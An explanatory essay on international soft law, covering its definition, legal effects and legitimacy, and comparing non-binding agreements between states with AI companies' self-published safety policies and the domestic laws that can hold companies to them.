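# Soft law in international regulation: when non-binding instruments count as legitimate, and how they differ from corporate declarations

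## What soft law is and why states use it

Soft law consists of written norms that states or international bodies adopt or endorse to guide conduct, but that are not legally binding. Governments use it in most fields of international regulation, including fisheries, bank capital, export credit and human rights. Lawyers disagree about what counts as soft law, and some would prefer to drop the term.

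A text that a company publishes about its own conduct can look very similar to soft law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states, has Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, in which governments recommend how companies that work across borders should behave. Suppose an AI company posts a safety policy on its website. Neither text is legally binding. But anyone who believes a company has violated the OECD Guidelines can complain to a National Contact Point, an office run by a participating government. Goldmann (2008), in *Inside Relative Normativity*, counts these proceedings among the ways international institutions exercise public authority. The AI company writes and interprets its policy alone, and can replace it at will.

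### Treaties, custom and the rest

International law has no parliament, so states make the rules themselves, mainly through treaties and custom. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, primarily applies these two kinds of rules. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Its parties must perform it in good faith, and a party that breaks it owes reparation to the states it has injured. A rule of customary law exists where states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

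Many other norms come out of intergovernmental organisations, which states set up and whose members are states. Most of these organisations have no power to bind their members. The UN Security Council does. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, may only recommend, and its texts remain recommendations even when the members call them declarations or charters, as Shelton explains in *Soft Law* (2008). These are the main forms of non-binding instrument, with a real case of each:

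- Resolution: a formal decision by an organisation's members, such as those with which the General Assembly set out to end driftnet fishing.
- Recommendation: advice to governments, such as the proposals that the High Commissioner on National Minorities of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe makes to individual countries.
- Code of conduct: a set of standards for an activity, such as the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.
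- Guidelines: more detailed instructions, such as the Bonn Guidelines of 2002, in which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity worked out how to share the benefits of genetic resources.
- Memorandum of understanding: a record of what the parties intend to do, such as those that the International Monetary Fund concluded with distressed states after the financial crisis of 2008.
- Summit or conference declaration: a closing statement of shared principles, such as the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development of 1992.

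States used soft law long before it had a name. Bantekas (2023) dates the rise of memoranda of understanding to the early 1900s, and Goldmann (2012), in *We Need to Cut Off the Head of the King*, finds early soft law in the wishes that delegates recorded at the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907. Lord McNair, a British judge, probably coined the term in the early 1970s, according to a footnote in Olsson's *Four Competing Approaches to International Soft Law*.

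### Where the boundary runs

Much of the disagreement over how to define soft law is about which property of a text matters. Many lawyers go by its legal form. Shelton's working definition covers any written international instrument, other than a treaty, that contains principles, standards or other statements of expected behaviour. On this view, a treaty is hard law even if its clauses require almost nothing.

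Other lawyers call a treaty soft if its wording is too vague or too conditional to enforce. The 1992 UN climate convention, for example, makes developing countries' obligations depend on how much money and technology rich countries transfer to them. Olsson considers a clause like that almost impossible to breach. Shelton thinks this is the more accurate use of the term, since a vague treaty is at least law, but follows the other usage for convenience.

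For company promises, the important disagreement is over whose texts count as soft law. Shelton accepts a category of private soft law, which non-state actors negotiate and adopt among themselves. Kalimo and Staal (2015), in *"Softness" in International Instruments*, object that a single label is too generic for so many kinds of text. They sort texts into public legal, public non-legal and private instruments, and they put even the UN Global Compact, a UN initiative for companies, in the private group. On the narrower usage, a state or an international body must have adopted or at least endorsed the text, so the AI company's safety policy is a corporate declaration rather than soft law. A corporate declaration is a statement of intended conduct that a company makes, and can change, on its own authority.

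The word "endorsed" leaves some cases unclear. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, written for the extractive industries, are hard to classify as purely public or purely private, because the American and British governments negotiated them with Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and oil companies such as BP and Shell.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

A yes-or-no label loses a good deal of information. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed a finer description, and the scheme often goes by the names of Abbott and Duncan Snidal, another of the five. It has three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to what they do. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct that it requires, permits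 or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to third parties, such as courts or secretariats, to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and perhaps to make further rules. Each can vary without the others, as some of their ratings show:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
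| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the action plan of the 1992 Rio conference | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

The states that signed the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, deliberately avoided legal obligation and specified that the accord could not go on the UN's register of treaties. The Montreal Protocol is binding and detailed, but its parties gave no outside body significant authority to implement it. On paper, at least, it differs from the Helsinki accord only in legal obligation.

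Abbott and colleagues deliberately left content and effect out of their scheme. A conference declaration may have exactly the same substance as a treaty, but states can respond to a breach with argument and political pressure, not with the legal claims and remedies a treaty allows. The group also noted that where courts and agencies are weak, the actors a norm is meant to govern mostly interpret it themselves, and vague wording then makes self-serving readings easier. A company's safety policy is close to the extreme case because, although it may be quite precise, it creates no obligation under international law, and the company interprets it unless it has delegated that to someone else.

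Shelton resists the idea of a sliding scale for obligation and holds that negotiators knowingly decide whether a text will be law, with nothing in between. The two positions are closer than they sound, since precision and delegation plainly come in degrees. They still differ on whether a treaty clause under which states must "endeavour" to do something is less binding, or fully binding but undemanding. The behaviour of governments favours Shelton's reading, because they take care over the line between law and non-law. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Memoranda of (Mis)Understandings (Part II)*, states have started to adopt internal drafting guidelines so that their officials do not create legal obligations by mistake.

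### Why states choose the weaker form

Promises between states are already hard to enforce, yet governments often choose a form that makes them weaker still. Guzman calls this puzzling because a state that leaves out binding force, dispute settlement or monitoring makes its own commitment less credible.

States use soft law partly because they can agree on it faster than on a treaty. Shelton gives climate change and collapsing fish stocks as examples of problems that develop faster than treaty negotiations. A non-binding text is also easier to revise, which helps when the subject is technical, the science is unsettled or states are not politically ready for binding commitments. Soft law is also often the only kind of text that states can realistically agree on.

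Uncertainty about future compliance can also lead states to prefer soft law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that breaching a binding agreement tends to cause a net loss, because the violator suffers retaliation or a worse reputation and the other side does not gain what the violator loses. If states suspect that one of them may later need to break the rule, a softer rule reduces the expected joint loss. They also argue that soft law suits coordination problems, where each state mainly wants to do what the others do, as with many technical standards. States then have little reason to cheat, and legal force adds little.

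Governments also choose soft law for domestic political reasons. Treaties generally need ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, and a non-binding text lets a government avoid that vote. Companies and campaign groups can rarely join a treaty, but they can sign a soft-law text and take part in its compliance procedures, which makes soft law attractive where the conduct at issue is largely private. Soft law can also put pressure on a state that would never consent to a treaty. For example, the UN General Assembly directed its driftnet ban at the fleets of both members and non-members.

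States also use soft law for less respectable reasons. A government under public pressure may want to look active while committing itself to very little. Shelton also reports criticism of the European Union's shift from directives to soft law after poorer member states joined. Critics said voluntary workplace rules ignored the imbalance of power between employers and employees. Shelton accepts that, if they were right, the shift may have served to weaken existing standards.

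### How it gains legal weight

A state that breaks a soft-law norm incurs no legal responsibility for doing so, and no other state can sue it before the ICJ on that ground. The norm may still become law in another way.

One way soft law can become binding is through custom. Support for a declaration can be evidence of what states believe the law to be, but states from different regions and political systems must also act accordingly. Space law developed in this way. Only two powers were active in space when the General Assembly adopted its declaration of legal principles for outer space, and many countries without a space programme helped to draft it. Whom the Universal Declaration of Human Rights binds depends on its legal status. If it is only a recommendation, it binds nobody. If it is an authoritative interpretation of the human-rights clauses in the UN Charter, it binds every UN member,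 and if it has become custom, it binds non-members as well. The whole text can hardly have become custom. Klabbers (2022), in *Inter-legality and the Conceptual Crises of Law*, points to the Declaration's right to paid holidays, which has remained largely illusory.

States use soft law both before and after they negotiate treaties. The UN Environment Programme issued principles for environmental impact assessment in 1987, and states wrote them into a convention on cross-border impacts in 1991. Once a treaty exists, its parties can use soft law to settle what they left open. The biodiversity convention's clause on traditional knowledge contained so many compromises that it nearly contradicted itself, and the Bonn Guidelines were an attempt to resolve some of the difficulties. But soft law does not always lead to a treaty. States spent twenty years negotiating the General Assembly's 1981 declaration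 against religious intolerance, and no treaty followed.

Governments can also copy a non-binding text into national law. It then binds people and companies at home while remaining non-binding between states. Similarly, businesses write the contract principles of UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for private law, into their agreements. Even a memorandum of understanding may have indirect legal consequences, which Zimmermann and Jauer (2021) examine. Under the doctrine of estoppel, for instance, a state that has led others to rely on its word may lose the right to go back on it.

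### The case against the concept

Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, made the best-known attack on soft law in 1983. In *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law*, he argued that international norms had traditionally all had the same status, whatever their origin, and that breaching any of them led to the same kind of responsibility. He thought lawyers who attributed some legal force to the resolutions of international organisations were blurring the line between law and non-law. His worry was political. According to Knop's *Introduction to the Symposium on Prosper Weil* (2020), Weil thought that international law existed to let very different states coexist and cooperate, and could do so only if it remained neutral and rested on their will. He feared that once norms gained force in the name of an "international community", a small group of states, either the most powerful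 or the most numerous, would impose its values on the rest.

Jan Klabbers of the University of Helsinki has objected to soft law since the 1990s, in articles on its "redundancy" and its "undesirability". Olsson reports that Klabbers rejects as simplistic the view that some agreement is better than none, because a soft agreement releases politicians from the duty to take measures that would work. Klabbers also argues that a non-binding norm is a contradiction, since norms exist to bind those they address, and that calling guidelines and codes "soft law" does not settle what they are. Because courts, in Klabbers's view, either apply a text as law or decline to apply it, Klabbers would presume that such texts are law unless someone rebuts the presumption. In *Governance by Academics*, Klabbers traces the idea of the non-binding memorandum of understanding to a single 1953 article by James Fawcett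 that had little evidence behind it.

The logical argument is not very convincing. Shelton observes that families, neighbours and business partners follow many norms that no law imposes, and nobody finds this contradictory. There is also evidence against the claim about courts. Alvarez's *The Relativity Apocalypse Is Nigh* describes judges and arbitrators who routinely cite sources of ambiguous status without clarifying whether those sources bind the parties.

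Alvarez's main reply to Weil is that the practice exists whatever lawyers call it. Soft norms dominate the regimes for food standards, civil aviation and international finance, and powerful states use them when it suits them, as they did in the Iran nuclear deal. Goldmann compares the call to abolish soft law with Don Quixote's fight against windmills. This answers the call for abolition but not Weil's concern about power, as Alvarez acknowledges. A multinational company at the top of a supply chain may favour soft law because it wants to keep its contractors free of binding labour obligations. Soft law also does not always support the treaties around it. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes cases in which the two work against each other.

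### Binding, effective, legitimate

Arguments about soft law often confuse three separate questions. One is whether a text is binding, which depends on what its authors intended, as far as its wording, form and context show this.

An instrument is effective if people change their conduct because of it. Only evidence can settle whether they do, and binding instruments are not always more effective than non-binding ones. The OECD's arrangement on export credits is by its own terms a non-binding "Gentlemen's Agreement", and most states observe it most of the time, whereas some treaties are too vague to guide anyone. Purely voluntary schemes for companies have a more mixed record. By March 2004, 416 companies had published reports that drew at least partly on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative, a disclosure scheme, but only 18 declared themselves fully in accordance with them.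 Domestic institutions also seem to matter. A study of 107 countries that Shelton cites found that democracy was the best predictor of implementation of the Basel Accord, a non-binding standard for banks.

A rule is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it or, in the sociological sense, if they do accept it. Treaties traditionally derive their legitimacy from state consent. Soft law has a weaker basis in consent, because organisations often adopt it by majority vote, no parliament ratifies it, and it can affect states that had no part in drafting it. Its success in changing conduct does not make up for the weaker consent. The OECD's PISA rankings of 15-year-old students, for example, are not binding and make no recommendations. But according to Goldmann, they push governments towards one particular concept of education, because governments that do not follow it risk public embarrassment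 every three years.

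## How an agreement between states differs in law from a company's statement

The intentions that decide whether a text is binding can be hard to establish. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 experts who draft and codify international law, has been working since 2023 on agreements that states do not intend to be binding. Its *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that members provisionally adopted five "draft conclusions" on 5 June 2026.

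These conclusions are not binding either. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, Fife (2026) explains on behalf of the drafting committee that they offer "elements of clarification". The committee rejected the phrase "clear guidance" as too prescriptive. Governments were wary of the project because they value non-binding agreements largely for their flexibility. The Commission still has to discuss the detailed indicators of intention and will not do so until 2027.

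### The definition

Draft conclusion 3, which Santalova reproduces in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states, between states and international organisations, or between international organisations. Under international law, the agreement "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding legal effects.

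The requirement of writing excludes oral agreements, though these too can be binding or non-binding. The drafters left the word "agreement" undefined, as the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, had proposed "mutual commitment" instead. Forteau, the member in charge of the topic, still stressed that it covers documents containing commitments, not every political text. The committee also avoided treaty terms by calling the states that join such an agreement "participants" rather than "parties" and saying that they "adopt" it rather than "conclude" it.

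States act through many bodies, so the definition also covers agreements by organs of government, territorial units, and agencies or instrumentalities of the state. This includes partnerships that towns form with foreign towns, often without any authority to make a treaty. The committee took part of the list from earlier texts on state immunity but left out their phrase "other entities" because readers could take it to mean private entities, which are outside the topic.

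An AI company's safety policy therefore falls outside the category of non-binding international agreements, as does a memorandum between a ministry and an AI company. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, treats writing, international character and participants that are subjects of international law as conditions that must all be met. Some cases are less clear. A state-owned company might count as an instrumentality of the state, and a text that governments and companies sign together, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, meets the definition at most between the governments. The Commission left out private entities only to limit its topic, and it did not decide what legal effect a company's promise has.

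The words "as such" distinguish the agreement's own force from the consequences that other rules may give it. For example, a non-binding agreement can count as later practice that helps interpret a treaty. It can also have binding effects in a participant's domestic law, which is why the drafters added "under international law". The participants also remain subject to international law, including its peremptory norms, from which states may not depart even by treaty.

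How far these consequences go is still disputed. Some members found it paradoxical that non-binding agreements could have legal implications, while others replied that such agreements do not exist in a legal vacuum. Santalova reports more caution about estoppel and good faith than about treaty interpretation. That caution is understandable, because a state loses much of the benefit of choosing a non-binding form if it must keep its promise whenever others have relied on it.

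### Finding the intention

Under the Commission's draft conclusion 4, whether an international agreement is binding depends on whether its participants intended to be legally bound. Contrary to this rule, Klabbers would presume that such texts are law until someone shows otherwise.

The participants must share the intention. Forteau's draft referred to the absence of "any intention" to be bound, and the committee changed this to "an intention" to emphasise a common one. A common intention may still be impossible to find, because one government may think it has signed a treaty while the other thinks it has signed a statement of policy, or because the same word may have different meanings in their domestic practice. Two members of the Commission also raised the problem of intentions that change after signature.

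Participants can state their intention in the text. If they do not, a reader has to infer it from several elements, considered together, case by case. The Commission has not yet adopted its list of these elements, but Fife mentions the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct. Negotiators can use the same elements to check that a draft will have the status they want.

Many governments now include a clause stating that their agreement is not legally binding. Forteau proposed that an express indication by all the parties should be "sufficient" to identify their intention, whether it says the agreement is binding or not binding. Draft conclusion 5, as adopted, covers only a clause denying binding force, and calls it "normally sufficient".

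The word "normally" allows for cases where the rest of the text contradicts the clause. For example, two governments might declare an agreement non-binding but also provide for the compulsory settlement of disputes under it. Non-lawyers often draft these texts, so the disclaimer may be a standard sentence that an official copied from another document. Some committee members also feared giving participants complete freedom to write obligations and then disown them. The committee considered tying the test to the moment of adoption, but noted that states which join later may not share the original participants' intention.

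Members disagreed about whether the clause should at least create a presumption. Supporters pointed out that the clause is common in diplomatic practice. Opponents thought a presumption would conflict with assessing all the elements together, and did not want anyone to infer that an agreement without the clause was binding. The adopted wording gives the clause great weight without making it conclusive. This leaves governments with somewhat less certainty, but probably not much less, since a government that wants a non-binding text can include the clause and leave out provisions that only make sense in a treaty.

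### A binding memorandum and a non-binding convention

A document's title is a poor guide to its legal status. In April 2009 ministers of Kenya and Somalia signed a "Memorandum of Understanding" about their continental shelves, the seabed where coastal states have rights to resources. Both countries wanted their claims beyond 200 nautical miles considered by a UN commission, which does not examine disputed areas unless every state in the dispute consents. Each therefore agreed not to object to the other's submission. Kenya registered the memorandum with the UN that June. Somalia's transitional parliament then rejected it, and the Somali prime minister asked the UN to treat it as "non-actionable".

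In *Maritime Delimitation* (2017), the International Court of Justice held that a memorandum between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty. It recorded in writing what the two states had agreed, under international law, and it contained a clause on entry into force. Kenya had registered it, and Somalia took nearly five years to object to the registration. The Somali parliament's vote against the memorandum made no difference, because it took effect on signature and Kenya had no reason to suppose that the Somali minister's signature was not enough. The Court nevertheless allowed the case to proceed, rejecting Kenya's argument that the memorandum committed the two states to settling their maritime boundary by other means.

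The dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea had the opposite result. Gabon relied on a "Convention" that the two presidents had allegedly signed at Bata in 1974 to settle their borders and the ownership of three small islands. Nobody could find an original. The International Court of Justice (2025) assumed, without deciding, that the presidents had signed the text, and acknowledged that at first sight it looked like a treaty. In it, the two states "ceded" land to each other and "recognized" each other's islands, and it had a provision on entry into force. But parts of the bargain depended on later agreements, and the evidence about the drafting was thin and contradictory.

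The judges gave most weight to what the two governments did afterwards. The governments never drew up the protocols that the text called for. Between 1979 and 2003 they held several rounds of negotiations over the same borders and islands, and neither mentioned the convention. Gabon did not invoke it even in its formal protests of 1990 and 1999. Gabon attributed this silence to good neighbourly relations and African traditions of dispute resolution, but the judges found no evidence for that and concluded that the convention was not a treaty.

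Both texts were on the UN's treaty register. The UN secretariat had told Equatorial Guinea that registration does not turn a document into a treaty. Registration is better seen as evidence of what a government thought at the time. Kenya registered its memorandum within about two months of signing it, while Gabon waited 29 years.

The Gabon judgment may be less useful for soft law than it looks. Several members of the Commission, including Fife, warned that the main question in the case had been whether the Bata text was a treaty or only a draft of one. A typical non-binding agreement, by contrast, is a finished text that its participants intend to follow. Governments that carry it out faithfully for decades show that they take it seriously, but not necessarily that they consider it law.

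A single text can also contain both binding and non-binding commitments. In 2013, 25 countries of west and central Africa signed the Yaoundé Code of Conduct against piracy and other crime at sea. According to Santalova, the code is expressly non-binding except for one provision on mutual assistance. The Jeddah Amendment to a similar code, the Djibouti Code of Conduct, makes a similar exception for consultations. Forteau had written that a binding provision automatically turns the whole agreement into a treaty. After another member raised these two codes, Forteau promised to address such exceptional cases in the commentary.

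It seems more natural to judge each provision separately. The signatories at Yaoundé indicated which promise they meant as law. Treating their whole code as a treaty would override that intention, which is supposed to decide what is binding. The *Yaounde Declaration on Maritime Safety and Security* calls the code "transitional", a step towards a binding agreement, and the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, notes that the code provides for an evaluation with that aim.

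### When a state makes a promise alone

A state can also bind itself without any agreement. The leading case is *Nuclear Tests*, which the ICJ decided in 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and other members of the government announced publicly that the 1974 series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that these statements bound France. A public declaration is binding if the state intends to be bound by it, and no other state has to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return.

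The Court based the declaration's binding force on good faith. Other states may rely on such a declaration and are entitled to demand that the state that made it respect it. The Court also held that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to change its mind. Australia and New Zealand had therefore obtained what they wanted, so the Court found nothing left to decide. France's legal obligation arose partly from statements at its press conferences, even though it had refused to appear before the Court.

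Critics have doubted that France intended to bind itself, and later judges were more careful. In 1986, in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, a chamber of the Court declined to treat a remark by Mali's head of state to a news agency as a binding promise. The two countries could have made an ordinary agreement, whereas France had almost no way to reassure the whole world except by a unilateral statement.

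In 2006 the International Law Commission summarised the law on unilateral declarations in ten Guiding Principles. Any state can bind itself by such a declaration, but only through someone with the authority to do so, such as its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The declaration must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt it should be read narrowly. It can be addressed to one state, to several or to the whole international community.

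A state may not revoke such a declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration provides about revocation, how far those owed the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. A government can avoid these limits by making clear that it is announcing a policy and not undertaking a legal obligation.

### Why a company cannot do the same

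If the chief executive of an AI company made a public promise as solemn and specific as the French one, it would bind nobody under international law. The rule in *Nuclear Tests* concerns the capacity of states to create international obligations for themselves, which companies lack. The ICJ also could not hear a complaint about the promise, since only states can be parties to cases before it.

Even a signed contract between a company and a government is not usually a treaty. In 1933 Iran granted an oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, after a dispute that the British government had taken to the League of Nations. When Iran nationalised the industry, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two states. The ICJ rejected the argument in 1952 and described the document as a contract between a government and a foreign company.

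International law gives companies rights in some cases. Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against states. In 1977 an arbitrator decided in *Texaco v. Libya* that international law governed certain oil contracts and that the companies had a limited international capacity to enforce them. But these rights depended on a state's agreement, by treaty or by contract. No comparable rule makes a company's own announcement binding, even if governments asked for it, as they did with the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

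No one can rely on a company's statement as an obligation under international law. Governments may rely on it politically, for instance by postponing legislation, but they do so at their own risk. The company can withdraw the statement, usually by a decision of its management or board. It can give up some of this freedom, for example by writing the policy into a contract with a customer. Publishing a policy on a website does not normally create a contract with everyone who reads it.

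Developers have used this freedom. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause training or delay deployment if its safety procedures could not keep up. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which dropped the original commitment to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic planned to do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company argued that the world would not become safer if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

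That may well be a good argument, but no customer, government or competitor had to agree to the change. If a state had made the original promise in binding form, others could have asked whether they had relied on it and whether circumstances had really changed so much. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reserved some of this freedom in advance. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI undertook to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

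### What can hold a company to its word

Domestic law does not generally force companies to keep voluntary promises, but focuses more on whether they mislead people. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the 1983 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

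The FTC has applied section 5 to many privacy policies, which resemble AI safety policies in that companies write them and often change them. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to pass on customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it to marketers and later rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC treated the original promise as deceptive, and also objected to the company applying the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway settled. A company may therefore be free to change a promise for the future, but not for people who have already acted on it.

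The comparison with AI safety has limits. A customer who hands over an address has an obvious interest in what happens to it, but it is harder to show that someone bought a chatbot subscription because the developer had promised to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. It is also hard to call a promise deceptive if the company meant it at the time and later withdrew it openly. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, so enforcement depends largely on the FTC's priorities, although many states have their own consumer laws.

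*Kasky v. Nike* concerned one of those state laws. In the 1990s Nike responded to criticism of its Asian suppliers by defending the workers' pay and conditions in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998, claiming that these statements were false. Nike argued that they were part of a public debate, where the US constitution protects speech most strongly. In 2002 California's highest court ruled four to three that they were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included potential customers.

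The ruling did not establish that Nike had lied. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without a decision, and in 2003 Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to a labour-monitoring group. The next year California's voters restricted such lawsuits to people who had lost money or property. *Kasky* still matters for factual statements such as "we completed these tests before release", but it is much less useful against a company that announces an intention and later abandons it.

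European Union law deals more directly with voluntary commitments. Under article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company's failure to keep a commitment in a code of conduct it has agreed to be bound by can count as misleading consumers. The commitment must be "not aspirational but … firm and … capable of being verified", and the company must have indicated in its commercial practice that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

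A promise to "take safety seriously" would clearly fail this test, but a promise to publish the results of specified tests before each release might pass. The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules for traders who undertake to be bound by it, so a policy that one company writes only for itself may not qualify. A regulator could avoid this problem by relying on a more general provision against misleading consumers about the extent of a trader's commitments. But the directive protects only consumers, and much of the market for advanced AI is sales to businesses.

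Investors can sue separately under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud. It covers false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. They must generally prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money as a result. They often fail when the statement was general. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had breached, because such codes express aspirations and do not guarantee conduct.

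More concrete statements about safety expose a company to more legal risk. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over what the company had told them about its safety record, and a federal judge allowed the case to proceed. The law they relied on protects people who bought the shares, so the miners' families had to base any claims on other law.

California has gone further for AI with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They may not make materially false or misleading statements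 about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Act turns part of a voluntary text into a legal duty, and nobody has to prove that a consumer or investor was misled. The developer still writes most of the standard against which the state will judge it. It can also change the framework without anyone's approval, although if the change is material it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company may therefore find it safer to delete an inconvenient commitment openly than to break it.

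### The two kinds of text compared

| | Non-binding agreement between states | Company's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Author | States, international organisations or both, including ministries and cities | One company |
| Addressee | Mainly the participants, sometimes companies or the public as well | Customers, investors, governments or the public |
| Amendment | The participants together, by whatever procedure they have chosen | The company alone, though some laws require it to publish changes |
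| Withdrawal | Any participant may leave, usually at a political cost | The company may withdraw it, unless a contract or statute prevents this |
| Remedy | No claim for breach of the text as such under international law, only protest, political pressure and any agreed review | No claim under international law, but possible domestic action for deception, breach of contract or breach of a statute |

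As the last row shows, a company that breaks its published safety policy can sometimes face a fine or a lawsuit, while a government that ignores a non-binding agreement usually faces neither. This legal difference does not determine which text is legitimate. Three governments could negotiate in secret, without consulting anyone their agreement affects, and still meet the Commission's definition. A company's policy would remain a corporate declaration even if the company consulted widely and let outsiders check its conduct.

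## What makes a non-binding rule legitimate

People may accept a rule without having good reason to. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy in the normative sense as the right to rule. Ruling here means making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. A survey could show whether people believe an institution has this right, but not whether their belief is justified. Protesters against the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, knew that most governments accepted it but thought those governments were wrong to do so.

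Legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning that people actually accept a rule, matters in practice because a non-binding rule depends heavily on people's willingness to follow it. But they may be willing because of good publicity, or because they have not looked closely. Most of the theoretical debate therefore concerns legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning whether the rule deserves acceptance.

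Legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. People disagree deeply about what justice requires, and Buchanan and Keohane point out that if everyone insisted on fully just institutions, none would be strong enough to make the world more just. Legitimacy also differs from self-interest. A legitimate rule gives those it addresses some reason to follow it even if they would have written it differently, much as club members have a reason to follow the rules they agreed to, even those they dislike.

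A non-binding rule can be legitimate because of who made it, how they made it, or what it achieves. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf, who studied the European Union, worked with input and output. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput and distinguished the three as participation *by* the people (input), consultation *with* the people (throughput) and results *for* the people (output).

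On Scharpf's account, good results (output) can offset a lack of participation (input), and poor results matter less if citizens approved the policy. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) explains that even an excellent procedure cannot replace citizens' influence or good results, but a corrupt or secretive one can discredit both. Supporters of soft law often rely on procedure, but even an exemplary consultation cannot make up for a useless code.

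### "Non-binding, no worries"

In 2018, as governments prepared to adopt the Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration, a non-binding UN text, anti-immigration groups began to call it a treaty in disguise. Its defenders replied that it was not binding. Several states pulled out, but 164 adopted it that December. Palosaari (2025), in *The phantom menace*, calls this defence the "non-binding, no worries" argument.

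The argument correctly answered the claim that the compact was secretly a treaty. It fails if governments also use it to show that nobody needs to justify or scrutinise such a text. That use assumes that only rules which restrict people need a justification, and that only legally binding rules restrict people.

The premise about restriction is reasonable, since a declaration that everyone ignores needs little defence. The international lawyers Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters accept a version of it in *The Exercise of Public Authority through Informal International Lawmaking* (2011). They argue that a problem of accountability is unlikely to arise unless someone exercises public authority, meaning action by public bodies that unilaterally determines what others do or reduces their freedom.

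Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) argue in *When Structures Become Shackles* that non-binding texts can constrain as much as treaties or more. One of their examples is the Financial Action Task Force, which blacklists even non-members over its non-binding recommendations on money laundering. Another is the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies from the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on common standards for approving medicines. Countries such as Brazil and China came under pressure to adopt these standards, although they had no part in writing them.

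Courts can also give a non-binding text force. In 2021 a Dutch district court ordered the oil company Shell to reduce its emissions. Dutch law contains an unwritten standard of proper social conduct, and the judges used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to interpret it. Shell had publicly supported the Guiding Principles, but the court considered that irrelevant. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024 but still held that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions.

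Soft law can also have subtler effects, such as changing the terms governments use. The migration compact refers to "regular" and "irregular" migration, never to "legal" and "illegal" migration, and governments now mostly do the same at formal meetings about the compact. Palosaari considers this one way soft law shapes policy, but leaves open whether it changes what anyone thinks of migrants. The change in wording hardly restricts anyone's freedom.

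So the argument holds for only some non-binding texts. *Democratic Legitimacy and Soft Law in the EU Legal Order* (Petropoulou Ionescu and Eliantonio, 2021) draws a similar distinction. It excludes the EU's green papers and white papers because these only prepare for laws that will later go through democratic institutions. It includes guidance on interpreting EU law, which can create new obligations in practice without a vote in any parliament.

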